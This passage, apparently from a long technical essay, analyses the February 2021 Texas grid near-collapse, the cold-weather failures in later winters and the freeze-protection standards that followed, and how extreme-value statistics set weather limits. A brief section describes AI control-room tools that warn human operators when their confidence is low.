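| 1:07 | 59.868 | Second-level alert | 0 |
| 1:20 | 59.944 | Highest alert and first order | 1,000 |
| 1:26 | 60.001 | Frequency briefly recovers | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | Second order | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | Third order | 5,000 |
| 1:51 | below 59.4 | Nine-minute timers start at power plants | 5,000 |
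| 1:54 | 59.304 | Lowest point | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | 59.306, then above 59.4 | Fourth order; timers stop | 8,500 |
| 2:02 | above 60 | Recovery, after a fifth order at 2:00 | 10,500 |

ERCOT began with customers who had agreed to cut their use. At 12:15 it called for 847 megawatts of these cuts, but the customers had up to 30 minutes to respond, and five more generators had failed or cut their output in the previous ten minutes. At 1:11 it disconnected another group of customers. This lowered demand by 423 megawatts but also reduced the reserve, because ERCOT had been counting on those customers to disconnect automatically if the frequency dropped.

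By 1:18 the loss of a single 133-megawatt unit was enough to lower the frequency by 0.031 hertz. The generators still running had little spare output and had already opened their governors. Reserves had fallen below 1,430 megawatts, the threshold for the highest alert, so ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 megawatts of load shedding.

That order worked for only a few minutes. Between 1:35 and 1:49, failures and reductions removed more than 3,000 megawatts of generation, three times what ERCOT had just shed. Bill Magness, ERCOT's chief executive, told The Texas Tribune (2021) that if operators had waited, three more units might have failed in the next minute, "and then you're sunk."

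### A gap in the automatic protection

Running at low frequency can damage a generator, so its owner may install a relay that disconnects it. In Texas, these relays had to be set to wait at least nine minutes at 59.4 hertz. The required delay was much shorter at lower frequencies. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected.

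Automatic load shedding is supposed to prevent this, but its first step was set at 59.3 hertz, and the lowest recorded frequency was 59.304. The timers at the power plants ran for more than four minutes. Automatic shedding disconnected only about 276 megawatts, which tripped because the frequency was so close to the setting, so operators had to shed the load themselves.

FERC and NERC say only that losing the 17,000 megawatts could "potentially" have blacked out the whole grid. A rough calculation supports their concern. The grid would have lost 28% of its generation, which was then about 60,400 megawatts. The automatic relays were required to be able to shed at least 25% of demand, or about 15,400 megawatts. Even if every required relay had worked, they might not have shed enough.

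If the frequency had dipped slightly further, it would have triggered the first automatic step, which would have disconnected about 3,100 megawatts. This could have stabilized the grid sooner, or it could have pushed the frequency or local voltages too high and tripped more plants. FERC and NERC concluded that only a detailed simulation could determine how far any resulting blackout would have spread.

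When the frequency rose quickly at 1:55 during the recovery, a 933-megawatt coal unit closed its turbine valves faster than its boiler could cool down, so pressure built up and the unit tripped. Swings in frequency caused 13 generator outages that night, totaling 3,959 megawatts. These responses are difficult to predict because the standards let owners check their generator models against frequency dips as small as 0.1 hertz, and a model that is accurate at 59.9 hertz may be wrong at 59.3.

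### Why a restart could have taken weeks

Most power plants need electricity to start. After a total blackout, operators rely on a few units that can start without outside power, in a process called a black start. Each unit sends power over a line to a larger plant, which then helps start the next. Operators have to reconnect customers in step with the growing supply, because too much or too little demand can shut down the section they have just restored. They then join the restored sections.

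Magness told ERCOT's board that restoring the grid after a total collapse could take weeks or longer, according to Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down, It Would Need A* (2021). This was an estimate, and Magness had reason to emphasize what ERCOT had avoided, since the governor was blaming it for the disaster. But Texas could not have expected much outside help, because its links to neighboring grids were small and the grid to the north was heading into its own emergency.

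The restart units were also in poor condition. FERC and NERC counted 28, including alternates, all with natural gas as their main fuel. At 1:45 a.m., four were out of service and two could run only at reduced output. Over the course of the event, 82% had an outage, a reduction in output or a failed start. Magness gave the board a lower figure, six of 13 plants, probably because his count left out some backup units and partial failures. The longest outage in his count was 127 hours.

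The Austin American-Statesman's *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid, but some* identifies several of the failures. A restart unit at the W.A. Parish plant near Houston shut down during the most dangerous part of the night. The plant in Denton was out for 48 hours, first because it lost its gas supply and then because equipment froze. None of the owners lost pay, because ERCOT never called for a black start. Customers were paying $13.7 million over two years for the service, under contracts that excused failure in the same weather that might have made a black start necessary.

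The gas facilities' need for electricity would also complicate a restart. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) found that the Texas operator had used simulations to verify that it had enough restart units. Those units would still need fuel, and the study recommended that the authorities assess how a blackout would affect the gas supply and that the gas and electricity industries write a joint restart plan. NERC has since studied the rest of the country in *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025).

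### What the operators had practiced

Load shedding was a standard procedure. The alert levels had written thresholds, and a formula divided each load-shedding order among the utilities, with 36% going to Oncor and 25% to CenterPoint. The utilities chose which circuits to disconnect and could switch most of them off remotely. Peter Cramton, vice chair of ERCOT's board at the time, told ABC13 (2022) that ERCOT's experts knew beforehand that there would be blackouts.

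The load shedding was on a new scale, much larger than operators had planned for. ERCOT had canceled its winter 2020 drills because of the pandemic, though it did hold restart training that year, which includes recovering from abnormal frequency. ERCOT's rules allowed 30 minutes to restore a minimum reserve after an emergency. On February 15, its operators ordered 9,500 megawatts of load shedding between 1:45 and 2:00. The orders grew from 1,000 megawatts to 3,000 and then 3,500 as the earlier ones proved too small, which looks more like judgment under pressure than a planned sequence.

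The longer part of the emergency went worse. At 1:12 a.m., according to NBC DFW's *ERCOT Messages Reveal Actions Prior to Massive Power Outage*, controllers warned that they might need "rotating outages", in which utilities cut power to different neighborhoods in turn. Many outages never rotated. To see why, suppose a city has 100 equal circuits. It reserves 25 for automatic load shedding and protects 35 that serve places like hospitals and water plants, leaving 40 to rotate. If the utility has to keep 10 circuits off at any given time, each of the 40 is off a quarter of the time. If it has to keep 40 off, all 40 stay off continuously.

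The Department of Energy's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021) lists load shedding in Harris County, which includes Houston. It affected 1.39 million customers and lasted until just after midnight on February 18. Austin's utility said it could not restore customers who had already lost power because it had nothing left to switch off in exchange.

ERCOT's operators sometimes told utilities to disconnect circuits that belonged to the second step of automatic load shedding. This met the immediate need but weakened the backup for the next emergency. FERC and NERC accepted that it could be the less harmful choice, but would have preferred circuits from the third step, which automatic load shedding is least likely to need.

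Better measurements might have helped one utility rotate outages. At times, more than 60% of its remaining load was on circuits reserved for automatic shedding, when the requirement was 25%. In principle it could have rotated outages through the surplus circuits, but to do that safely it needed to know the load on each circuit as conditions changed. That afternoon, a control center in Travis County also lost all monitoring or control for more than two and a half hours, according to Department of Energy records.

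### Can people make up for a bad model?

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped found resilience engineering, which studies how organizations cope with events they didn't plan for. They argue that no set of procedures covers everything, and that complex systems keep working partly because people adjust to what the designers missed. Woods uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its limits.

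At 4:17 a.m., a few hours after the near-collapse in Texas, the lines crossing MISO's territory were congested enough to justify cutting back the power flowing to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the operator north of Texas. That would also have reduced Texas's imports. MISO's operators knew both neighbors were in trouble, so they held off until 7:30 while PJM shut down some wind generation to relieve the lines. An automatic rule that considered only MISO's lines would probably have made the cut more than three hours sooner.

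The events in ERCOT's control room also support the claim, but they show what people need to adapt. The operators had time, since 34 minutes passed between the first order and the lowest frequency. They had a remedy that worked regardless of why the plants were failing. Some of the reserve figures on their screens were out of date because companies had been slow to update them, but the operators could trust the frequency reading because it did not depend on any forecast or list of equipment.

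Operators elsewhere lacked one or more of these. In 2003, FirstEnergy's staff had most of an hour, but they trusted their screens and silent alarms over the people telephoning them, and made matters worse by assuring other control rooms that nothing was wrong. Operators in Québec had only seconds in 1989. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, the final cascade took about half a minute, which was too little time to diagnose it and respond.

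Studying the successes makes it easy to overstate the case for human adaptability. At a board meeting that month, Cramton called ERCOT's control room staff "heroes", according to Community Impact's *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021). When operators make a similar judgment and it turns out badly, investigators tend to record it as operator error. The load shedding that saved the Texas grid also cut power to gas facilities that its power plants depended on.

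### If a verified controller ran the grid

The operators' work would be easiest to automate for the four minutes the frequency spent below 59.4 hertz. A relay could shed load whenever the frequency stayed that low for one minute, faster and more reliably than a chain of telephone calls and switching orders. FERC and NERC recommended a similar fix, perhaps raising the frequency at which the first step of automatic load shedding begins.

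Proving that such a controller is safe would be harder, because the proof would have to cover how generators behave both as the frequency falls and as it recovers, including boilers like the one that tripped at 1:55. Shedding load in smaller steps might protect those units, but it would keep the grid at a low frequency for longer. The designers would need to know how fast a recovery each plant can tolerate, and the existing models were not tested for that.

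MISO's decision to wait would be even harder to replace with software, because it depended on knowing about emergencies in other territories and on another company's willingness to help. A controller could make the same decision only if it had that information and the grids had agreed in advance on what help they had to give each other. Otherwise operators would still have to step in, and they would have less practice if software handled every ordinary disturbance. They would take over only when the software's assumptions had failed, which is when the job is hardest, so regular drills would matter even more than they did in 2021.

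AI tools for control rooms have so far mostly left authority with people. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot et al., 2021) describes a competition for AI agents that recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines on a simulated grid. Marot and colleagues expected human operators to remain in charge for the foreseeable future because grids have to be so reliable. An agent therefore had to warn the operator in advance when it had little confidence in its recommendations. Each warning used up part of a limited budget that represented the operator's attention, so an agent could not issue warnings constantly.

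In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator would take a more modest step and pilot a generative AI program called Genie. Genie would first analyze reports of equipment outages, which engineers had been reading and entering into their software by hand. That could help with failures like those of 2003 and 2011, when an outage was public or easy to confirm but missing from someone's model. A mistake in the analysis could also put a wrong entry into the model that operators rely on.

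An agent that reports when its confidence is low is a kind of runtime monitor, but it can assess only the conditions that its measurements and training allow it to recognize. If it has never encountered a boiler that trips when the frequency recovers, it may confidently recommend a large cut in load without a warning. Operators would then have to decide how far to trust the absence of a warning, as FirstEnergy's staff did when their alarms stopped.

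## Cold-weather grid emergencies from 2011 to the present

The February 2021 storm was the fourth in ten years in which cold disabled enough power plants to endanger an American grid. FERC and NERC had investigated the earlier ones and identified the equipment that froze. Much the same failure happened over a larger area in December 2022.

### The record since 2011

| Event | Region | Generation lost (MW) | Load shed (MW) | Main causes |
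|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Texas and the Southwest | 29,700 | Yes | Freezing, gas outages |
| January 2014 | Texas, central and eastern U.S. | 19,500 | Yes | Cold, gas supply |
| January 2018 | South-central U.S. | 15,800 | None, but voluntary cuts | Freezing |
| February 2021 | Texas and south-central U.S. | 61,300 | 23,418 | Freezing 44%, fuel 31% |
| December 2022 (Elliott) | Eastern U.S. | 90,500 | 5,400 | Freezing and fuel, 55% together |
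| January 2024 | Much of the U.S. | – | None | – |
| January 2025 | Eastern and Texas grids | 71,022 | None | Mechanical and electrical 54%, fuel 23%, freezing 18% |
| January–February 2026 | Eastern two-thirds of the U.S. | Similar to 2025 | None | – |

The generation figures through 2022 come from a FERC series (2023), and the 2025 figure comes from FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025). RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Review January Winter Storm Performance* (2025) reports no major incidents for January 2024.

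The last three megawatt totals count generation that failed during the storm and was missing at the worst moment, but exclude plants that were already offline. For Elliott, the generation counted this way was 13% of the eastern grid's expected supply. Including the plants already offline raises the share to about 18%, according to Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems ‘still likely’*.

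FERC describes the three oldest figures only as unplanned outages related to cold, so they may not be measured the same way as the others. The size of the increase from 2011 to 2021 also depends heavily on the measure used. The losses in the table roughly doubled, but in their 2021 report FERC and NERC also give a comparison in which they more than quadrupled, from 14,702 megawatts to 65,622.

### The same parts froze each time

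The inquiries into the 2011, 2018 and 2021 freezes all found problems with the same equipment: sensing lines, transmitters, valves, water lines and wind turbine blades. A sensing line is a thin pipe that carries pressure from a boiler or other equipment to an instrument. The fluid inside hardly moves, so it freezes easily. When it freezes, the plant's controls receive a false reading and may shut down a unit that could have kept running. FERC and NERC estimated that protecting instruments and turbine blades could have reduced the ERCOT capacity affected by freezing in 2021 by 67%.

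The 2021 weather also had precedents. Dallas and Houston were colder on several days in 1983. After another freeze in 1989, Texas's utility regulator recommended that plants prepare better for winter, but no rule required them to, and the 2011 inquiry found that the work had lapsed. That inquiry recommended winter preparation again and noted that wind speeds up heat loss. NERC's review of the 2014 storm also advised owners to update their winter preparations.

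The inquiry into the 2018 event led to the first mandatory cold-weather rules, issued as revisions to the emergency standard EOP-011 and related standards. FERC approved them in August 2021, and they took effect in April 2023, after both the 2021 storm and Elliott. They required owners to have a plan that included freeze protection but did not require any specific protection. In November 2021, FERC and NERC recommended requiring owners to identify and protect the components that cold could disable. No such rule existed when Elliott arrived 13 months later.

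Voluntary advice was unlikely to work because plant owners bore the costs while customers got most of the benefit. An owner pays for heaters, insulation and inspections every year. If the plant freezes, the owner loses some sales, which can be expensive when prices spike, but customers lose heat and light. An owner who skips the work also has lower costs than a competitor who does it, and in most winters the omission goes unnoticed.

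These delays are mostly evidence about institutions, because investigators had found the missing facts by 2011 and planners could have used them without new science. The industry could have corrected the error by changing the model to expect more failures or by changing the plants to perform as the model assumed, but for a decade it did too little of either.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Between December 21 and 26, 2022, arctic air and strong winds crossed the eastern half of the United States. In the parts of the Southeast where the temperature fell below 15 degrees Fahrenheit, it dropped by an average of 35 degrees in 12 hours, compared with 21 degrees in the 2021 storm. More than 1,700 generating units had a combined 3,565 outages, reductions in output or failures to start.

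Gas plants accounted for 63% of the capacity lost during Winter Storm Elliott and coal plants for 23%, Utility Dive reports. About 10,000 megawatts of the gas outages happened when pipeline operators curtailed firm supplies, which are supposed to be guaranteed. In Texas in 2021, many plants had run short of gas because they had bought it on weaker contracts, but during Elliott even plants with firm contracts ran short because the pipelines didn't have enough gas.

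FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) found that about 80% of freeze-related failures again occurred at temperatures above the unit's documented minimum, compared with 81% in 2021. A grid operator who relied on owners' stated limits would therefore have made nearly the same mistake in both storms.

Operators also underestimated demand. The largest forecast error was 12.5%, and one operator in the Carolinas underestimated its peak by 10% the day before. For a utility expecting 20,000 megawatts, a 10% error means finding roughly 2,000 more overnight, when plants may need hours to start and gas is hard to buy. The operator for much of the Southeast has since added wind speed to its demand model. Wind draws heat out of houses as well as power plants, so leaving it out made planners underestimate demand and overestimate supply.

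The load shedding was in the Southeast, on December 23 and 24. Kentucky's largest utilities, LG&E and KU, were among the utilities that cut off customers. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) attributes their rolling blackouts partly to their own plants and partly to the loss of outside help. Neighbors curtailed imports, and a group of utilities that shared emergency reserves withdrew its capacity, because PJM and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) were also losing plants as demand rose. One storm can eliminate a neighbor's surplus just when it is needed, although planners who count on imports usually assume that surplus will be available in an emergency.

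### How shared weather changes the odds

A small calculation shows why cold is so much more dangerous than ordinary breakdowns. Suppose a grid has 100 identical generators, each with a 5% chance of being out of service on a given day. If they fail independently, the number that are out, X, follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k)

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k generators out of 100. Adding up the probabilities from k = 20 to 100 gives the chance of losing at least 20 generators on the same day, which is about 0.0000001, or one in 9.5 million.

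Now suppose that each generator has a 4% chance of being out on most days but a 24% chance on the coldest 5% of days. The average is the same:

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%

The chance of losing at least 20 generators is about 85% on a cold day and negligible on other days. The overall chance is therefore about 0.05 × 85%, or 4.3%, which is one day in 23. The loss is now about 400,000 times more likely, although each generator's average reliability is unchanged.

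The variance of X shows where the extra risk comes from. If n is the number of generators and p is the failure rate on a given day, then

Var(X) = n × E[p(1 − p)] + n² × Var(p)

The first term, about 4.6, comes from ordinary chance. The second, 19, comes from the shared weather and grows with the square of n, so building more generators of the same kind doesn't dilute it. With thousands of them, the chance of losing a fifth of the fleet rises toward 5%, the share of cold days.

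The dependence is also easy to overlook. In this example, the correlation between any two generators' outages is only 0.04, so someone comparing two plants' records would probably conclude that the outages were unrelated. To detect the dependence, the planner has to look at outages across the whole fleet on cold days.

### Measuring the dependence and recalculating credits

In *A Time-Dependent Model of Generator Failures and Recoveries* (2019), Murphy, Sowell and Apt analyzed 23 years of data on 1,845 generators in PJM's market. Planning models usually gave each generator fixed probabilities of failing and recovering. Their model let both probabilities vary with temperature and demand. They found significant temperature dependence in every type of generator, strongest for gas and diesel units in the cold and nuclear units in the heat. Their model predicted outages considerably better than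 the usual method.

This affects how planners calculate a plant's capacity credit, the share of its full output that they count toward meeting demand. Traditionally, they credited a conventional plant with its capacity minus its average forced outages. In the example, each generator would get a 95% credit, but on cold days the fleet delivers only 76% on average. If nearly all the risk of a shortage falls on those days, the credit should be much closer to 76%.

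PJM now credits plants using effective load-carrying capability, a method that simulates the grid under many weather conditions and estimates how much a plant contributes when supply is short. In its auction for 2025–26, PJM credited gas combustion turbines without backup fuel at about 62% of their capacity and nuclear plants at 95%. The method makes reserve margins more realistic, but the credits still depend on which weather and outages the simulation includes.

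Outage rates also vary between regions. Goggin (2026), a consultant, told Congress that when demand peaked during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, 25% of gas capacity was out in SPP, 12% in PJM and 7% in MISO. In the same regions, the rates were 11%, 18% and 11% for coal and 1%, 7% and 2% for wind. Outage rates do not count working turbines that stand idle for lack of wind, so the wind figures look more favorable than they are.

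### From advice to enforceable standards

FERC approved EOP-012, the first national standard to require physical freeze protection, in February 2023, two months after Winter Storm Elliott and 12 years after the 2011 freeze. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* reports that FERC found the first version unclear about which plants it covered and its deadlines too open-ended. A second version, which FERC also ordered tightened, took effect in October 2024.

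The third version, EOP-012-3, has been in force since October 2025. Each owner must use past weather to calculate an extreme cold temperature for the site and prepare the plant to run at that temperature. Owners have 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new protection, so some of the work could continue until late 2029. Plants that enter service in or after October 2027 must be able to run at the calculated temperature from their first day. An owner can still declare that some protection is impractical, but regulators must now validate the claim and review it every 36 months.

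A separate standard, EOP-011-4, addresses the dependence of gas and electricity systems on each other. It requires grid operators to prioritize keeping power on at critical gas facilities when they shed load. But freeze protection at those facilities remains voluntary in most of North America, and even a perfectly insulated gas-fired power plant stops if its gas supply freezes.

Early compliance data look good, with one inconsistency. According to NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025), owners reported that 99% of their winter capacity could operate at the calculated temperature and about 11,900 megawatts could not. But owners of about 46,000 megawatts, or 4% of the total, also reported a minimum operating temperature warmer than the one at which their units were supposed to run.

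NERC suggested some innocent explanations for the discrepancies. A unit inside a building may keep working when the outside air is too cold for it, and a unit that is already running produces its own heat. But NERC warned that the discrepancies could put incorrect data into grid operators' plans. The rules let an owner report the lowest temperature at which the unit has run for at least an hour, which may be a poor guide to how it will perform on a windy night or when started from cold. After the emergencies of 2021 and 2022, owners' reports are not strong evidence of what a plant can do.

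### What the latest winters show

Power plants performed better in January 2025 than in either of the two earlier disasters. Peak generation losses were 57,396 megawatts on the eastern grid, 37% less than during Elliott, and 13,990 megawatts in Texas, 59% less than in 2021. Operators shed no load, even though PJM and several southeastern operators set winter demand records.

FERC and NERC credit better preparation, but the weather was also milder. In Texas, average temperatures stayed at or below freezing for 1.7 consecutive days in the worst of the January 2025 storms, compared with 6.4 in 2021. In the Southeast, temperatures fell about half as fast as in Elliott. The fleet did improve, but the comparison cannot show how much of the 37% or the 59% came from insulation and how much from milder cold.

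The causes are ambiguous too. Freezing accounted for 18% of the outages in January 2025, down from 44% in 2021. Successful freeze protection would produce such a decline, but only 42% of the outages had a reported cause. The largest category was mechanical and electrical failure, and in 2021 those failures had become more common as the temperature fell. Some of the decline in freezing may therefore reflect a change in which cold-related failures occur, or in how owners label them. NERC also found that forced outages over the whole winter of 2024–25 were consistent with past performance. This finding doesn't rule out progress, because freeze protection makes a difference on only a few days of the year.

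Some of the best evidence of improvement comes from Texas, where several storms have tested power plants since the state began requiring and inspecting winter preparations. In three storms in 2024 and 2025, outages at plants other than wind and solar stayed near 8,000 to 10,000 megawatts, according to Power Magazine, compared with more than 30,000 in 2021.

Demand forecasting has improved less steadily. The worst error by any operator rose to 14% in the January 2024 storms, then fell to 9.2% in January 2025. The Carolinas operator whose peak forecast was off by 10% in Elliott came within 0.5% in January 2025. FERC's September 2026 findings on the winter of 2025–26 still listed forecasting among the areas needing work.

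Last winter's storms, Fern and Gianna, caused outages of about the same size as those of January 2025. Again there was no load shedding, but Robb (2026), who heads NERC, called Fern a "near-miss event" in *Testimony of James B. Robb*. He told Congress that operators had declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level, and that the Department of Energy had issued 20 emergency orders. The storm was also milder than forecast, and closed schools and businesses reduced demand. About a million people lost power anyway, mostly because ice brought down trees and local lines. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports that transfers between regions were key to avoiding load shedding. A storm that strained every region at once, as Elliott nearly did, would leave less power to transfer.

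ERCOT estimated that demand on the Texas grid would have peaked at 84,558 megawatts on the Monday morning of Fern if large users had not cut theirs by nearly 9,000. Cryptocurrency miners accounted for about 4,100 megawatts of the cut and oil and gas operations for about 4,200. ERCOT's planning model assumes a cut of only 5,000 megawatts or so in a severe storm. Whether planners can count on the larger amount again depends partly on why the oil and gas companies used less power. The reduction was a real benefit to the grid if they were avoiding high prices, but it came with a loss of fuel if they were shutting frozen wells.

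## What historical weather records can and cannot bound

EOP-012 requires power plants to be able to run at an "extreme cold" temperature that their owners calculate from past weather. A safety proof for a grid would need a similar limit, such as a lowest temperature or a highest demand for heating, and the proof would hold only while the weather stayed within that limit. In Texas, a limit based on a long record would have covered most of the cold in February 2021, but in the Pacific Northwest that June, the heat exceeded a limit calculated from 70 years of data by more than 4 degrees Celsius.

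### Return periods and extreme-value fits

An event with a return period of T years has a 1/T chance of happening in any given year. A 100-year temperature can therefore occur twice in a decade or not at all in a lifetime. The chance that a 40-year record contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

so about two-thirds of such records contain none, and anyone who wants the 100-year value has to extrapolate.

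The usual method takes the most extreme value from each year and fits a generalized extreme value distribution, which has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. The T-year value is

z = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1]

The distribution has an upper limit only when ξ is negative, and that limit is μ − σ/ξ. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes a logarithm. For extreme cold, analysts reverse the sign of the temperatures and use the same formula.

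Suppose the hottest day of the year somewhere follows this distribution with μ = 30°C, σ = 1.7 and ξ = −0.2. The value of μ is invented, but σ and ξ match a fit in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022). The true 100-year temperature is then 35.1°C. An analyst with 40 years of data has to estimate all three parameters, and the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for the 100-year temperature of about 33.6 to 36.6°C. This place reaches 33.6°C about once in 16 years and 36.6°C about once in 1,800.

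The upper limit is much harder to estimate, because it depends so heavily on the shape. With the same location and scale:

| Shape | 100-year temperature (°C) | Upper limit (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 33.6 | 34.3 |
| −0.2 | 35.1 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 37.8 | None |

Forty years of data give a 95% interval for the shape parameter of roughly −0.38 to −0.02, which covers nearly the whole range in the table. All of this also assumes that the distribution is right and that the climate isn't changing.

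### Texas had seen such cold before

Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues (2021), in *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap*, estimated how much heating today's Texans would have needed in earlier cold snaps. For each hour since 1950, they calculated how far the temperature fell below 65 degrees Fahrenheit and averaged the result across the Texas grid, weighting each place by its 2020 population. They left the 2021 winter out of their return-period estimates, so a planner could have made the same estimates before that winter.

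Over the worst six hours, the December 1989 storm was substantially more severe than the February 2021 storm. Over the worst two days, they were about equal, and storms in 1951, 1962 and 1983 would have required at least 90% as much heating. A planner who assumed that heating need per person would never exceed its maximum since 1950 would have been right about the worst six hours and at least nearly right about the worst two days. ERCOT instead based its outage figures on three recent winters.

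The long weather record is a better guide to cold across the region than at each location. In 2021, the cold had a return period of less than 50 years across most of the Texas grid, but the return period exceeded 50 years in a band from south-central to southeast Texas, and 100 years at some locations. A substantial share of the state's people and gas-fired plants are in that band. Texas Climate News' *Texas could have foreseen 2021 cold-wave disaster, new study concludes* (2022) reports a later finding that the cold lasted longer in some places than any before it.

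The appendix in which FERC and NERC compared five cold spells also shows that some earlier ones lasted longer or got colder than the 2021 storm. Dallas–Fort Worth stayed below freezing for 12.3 days in December 1983, compared with six to seven days in 2021. Houston fell to 7 degrees Fahrenheit in 1989 and 10 in 2021. The comparison is less clear for wind and ice. The 1989 cold came with little snow or ice, while 2021 brought three waves of precipitation in a week. On Houston's coldest day in 2021 the wind averaged 19 miles per hour, compared with 13 in both 1983 and 1989, but in Dallas it was unusually light. A limit on temperature alone would not have covered the wind and precipitation the plants faced.

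A limit on temperature also does not set a limit on electricity demand. The Texas grid got through the 1989 storm with less than three hours of rolling blackouts. Since then the state has grown, and electricity now heats about 55% of its homes and commercial buildings. Doss-Gollin and colleagues cite a forecast that the population will grow another 40% between 2020 and 2050. A planner could keep using the 1989 temperatures, but would have to recalculate every few years how much demand they would produce.

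### The heat that a good fit ruled out

Philip and colleagues studied the hottest day of each year, averaged over a region that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. The highest value from 1950 to 2020 was 34.0°C (93°F). In late June 2021 the regional average reached 39.7°C (103°F).

They first fitted a distribution to the data through 2020, with a location that rose along with global temperature. It described those years very well, and its upper limit was 35.5°C, give or take 1.3. By that calculation the heat wave was impossible. It exceeded even the top of the uncertainty range by almost 3 degrees. They then tried two other ways of fitting:

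| Data used | Shape | Return period of the 2021 heat |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2020 | About −0.4 | Infinite, since the heat is above the limit |
| Through 2020, rejecting any fit that makes the 2021 heat impossible | About −0.2 | At least 10,000 years |
| Through 2021 | About −0.2 | About 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

They considered none of the three fully satisfactory but used the last for their main estimate. A planner in 2020 could have used only the first, because the other two depend on knowing that the heat wave happened.

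A longer record would not have helped much here. The station at New Westminster, near Vancouver, has data going back to 1875, with some gaps. The highest temperature recorded there before 2021 was 37.6°C, and in 2021 it reached 41.4°C.

Philip and colleagues give two possible explanations for the heat wave. The region may have been very unlucky, in which case the heat wave came from the same distribution as earlier ones and the fitted distribution was wrong in the tail. Or processes that reinforce one another may have amplified the heat in a way that doesn't happen in ordinary heat waves. They assumed the first and left the second for later research. If the second is right, records of even a thousand years of ordinary summers would be little help in estimating how hot such an event can get.

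In either case, the 35.5 degree limit came from the shape of a fitted curve, and nothing in atmospheric physics required the temperature to stop there. It is easy to mistake such a limit for a physical one when building a formal model, because "the distribution has an upper limit" looks like the kind of premise a proof needs.

### Is stationarity dead?

A return period normally assumes stationarity, meaning that weather statistics stay the same over time. *Stationarity Is Dead* (Milly et al., 2008) argued that human-caused climate change had undermined this assumption and that water managers should stop using it as their default. When these statistics change, past frequencies are inaccurate estimates of future ones, so a "100-year" label goes out of date.

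The 2021 heat wave shows how quickly that can happen. Philip and colleagues estimated that warming had made such an event at least 150 times more likely. If warming reaches 2 degrees above preindustrial levels, their best estimate is that the same heat would return every five to ten years, though the uncertainty is large.

In a 2014 paper subtitled *Stationarity Is Immortal!*, the hydrologists Montanari and Koutsoyiannis argued that a nonstationary model is justified only when analysts can explain and predict how the statistics will change. Otherwise, a trend fitted to a short record may be part of a slow natural swing, and projecting it forward gives false confidence. They preferred stationary models with enough uncertainty to cover such swings.

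A statistical fit for extreme heat in the Pacific Northwest clearly has to account for warming, but the fit that failed already did. It was nonstationary, with the region's hottest days warming about twice as fast as the globe. Warming since the late 1800s made the heat wave about 2 degrees hotter, well under half of the 5.7 degrees by which it broke the record. Adjusting for the trend moves the whole curve, but the shape of its tail still has to be guessed.

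Doss-Gollin and colleagues describe a broad consensus that cold extremes should become less frequent in most places as the climate warms, which gives planners a reason to discount storms from the 1980s. But researchers disagree about the effect of the Arctic warming faster than the middle latitudes. Some argue that this weakens the jet stream and lets Arctic air spill south more often. Others find the link weak, or hard to tell from natural variation.

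Doss-Gollin and Farnham (2021) leave the question open but argue that designers should not ignore the historical cold snaps either way. That seems right for a safety premise. Evidence that a 1989-style storm has become rarer could justify assigning it a lower probability, but removing it from the uncertainty set would require showing that it can no longer happen.

### What "extreme cold" means in EOP-012

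NERC's *EOP-012-3 Requirement R1* defines a site's extreme cold temperature as the lowest 0.2 percentile of hourly temperatures in December, January and February since the start of 2000. Those three months have about 2,160 hours, so a site spends about 4.3 hours of an average winter below its "extreme" temperature. Over 25 winters this adds up to 108 hours, or four and a half days, and most of those hours could come from a single storm.

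NERC's *Calculating Extreme Cold Weather Temperature* (2024) includes an example, using data that begin in 2012, in which the calculated temperature is about 2°F. The coldest hour in those data was −11°F, and 35 hours were at 1°F or below.

The start date also excludes the Texas storms of 1983 and 1989. An earlier start date would help only somewhat, because the percentile would still discard about four hours for every winter added.

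NERC's standard *Extreme Cold Weather Preparedness and Operations* requires plants that enter service from October 2027 to be able to run at the calculated temperature for 12 hours in a sustained 20-mile-per-hour wind. It sets no wind speed or duration for older plants, although their plans must include whatever wind protection the owner judges necessary. Units that don't normally run below freezing but may be called on in an emergency are exempt from the capability requirement, and those may be the units operators turn to in the worst hours.

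An owner can also claim an exemption if freeze protection would force a plant into early retirement or stop a new one from being finished. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) describes objections from the Union of Concerned Scientists and a council of grid operators that these criteria are too subjective. FERC kept the criteria but required NERC to confirm that the definition of extreme cold is adequate and to file reports every two years from October 2026 to October 2034. Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Response Risk Element* says that until October 2027, regulators will not penalize errors in calculating the temperature.

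These choices can be defended on cost, since protecting every plant against the coldest hour on record would be expensive. But a model still needs to cover temperatures colder than the calculated one. A sound model could rule out freezing at a fully protected plant above that temperature, but it would have to include the possibility that the plant fails below it, and that many plants fail together.

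### Benchmark weather for transmission planners

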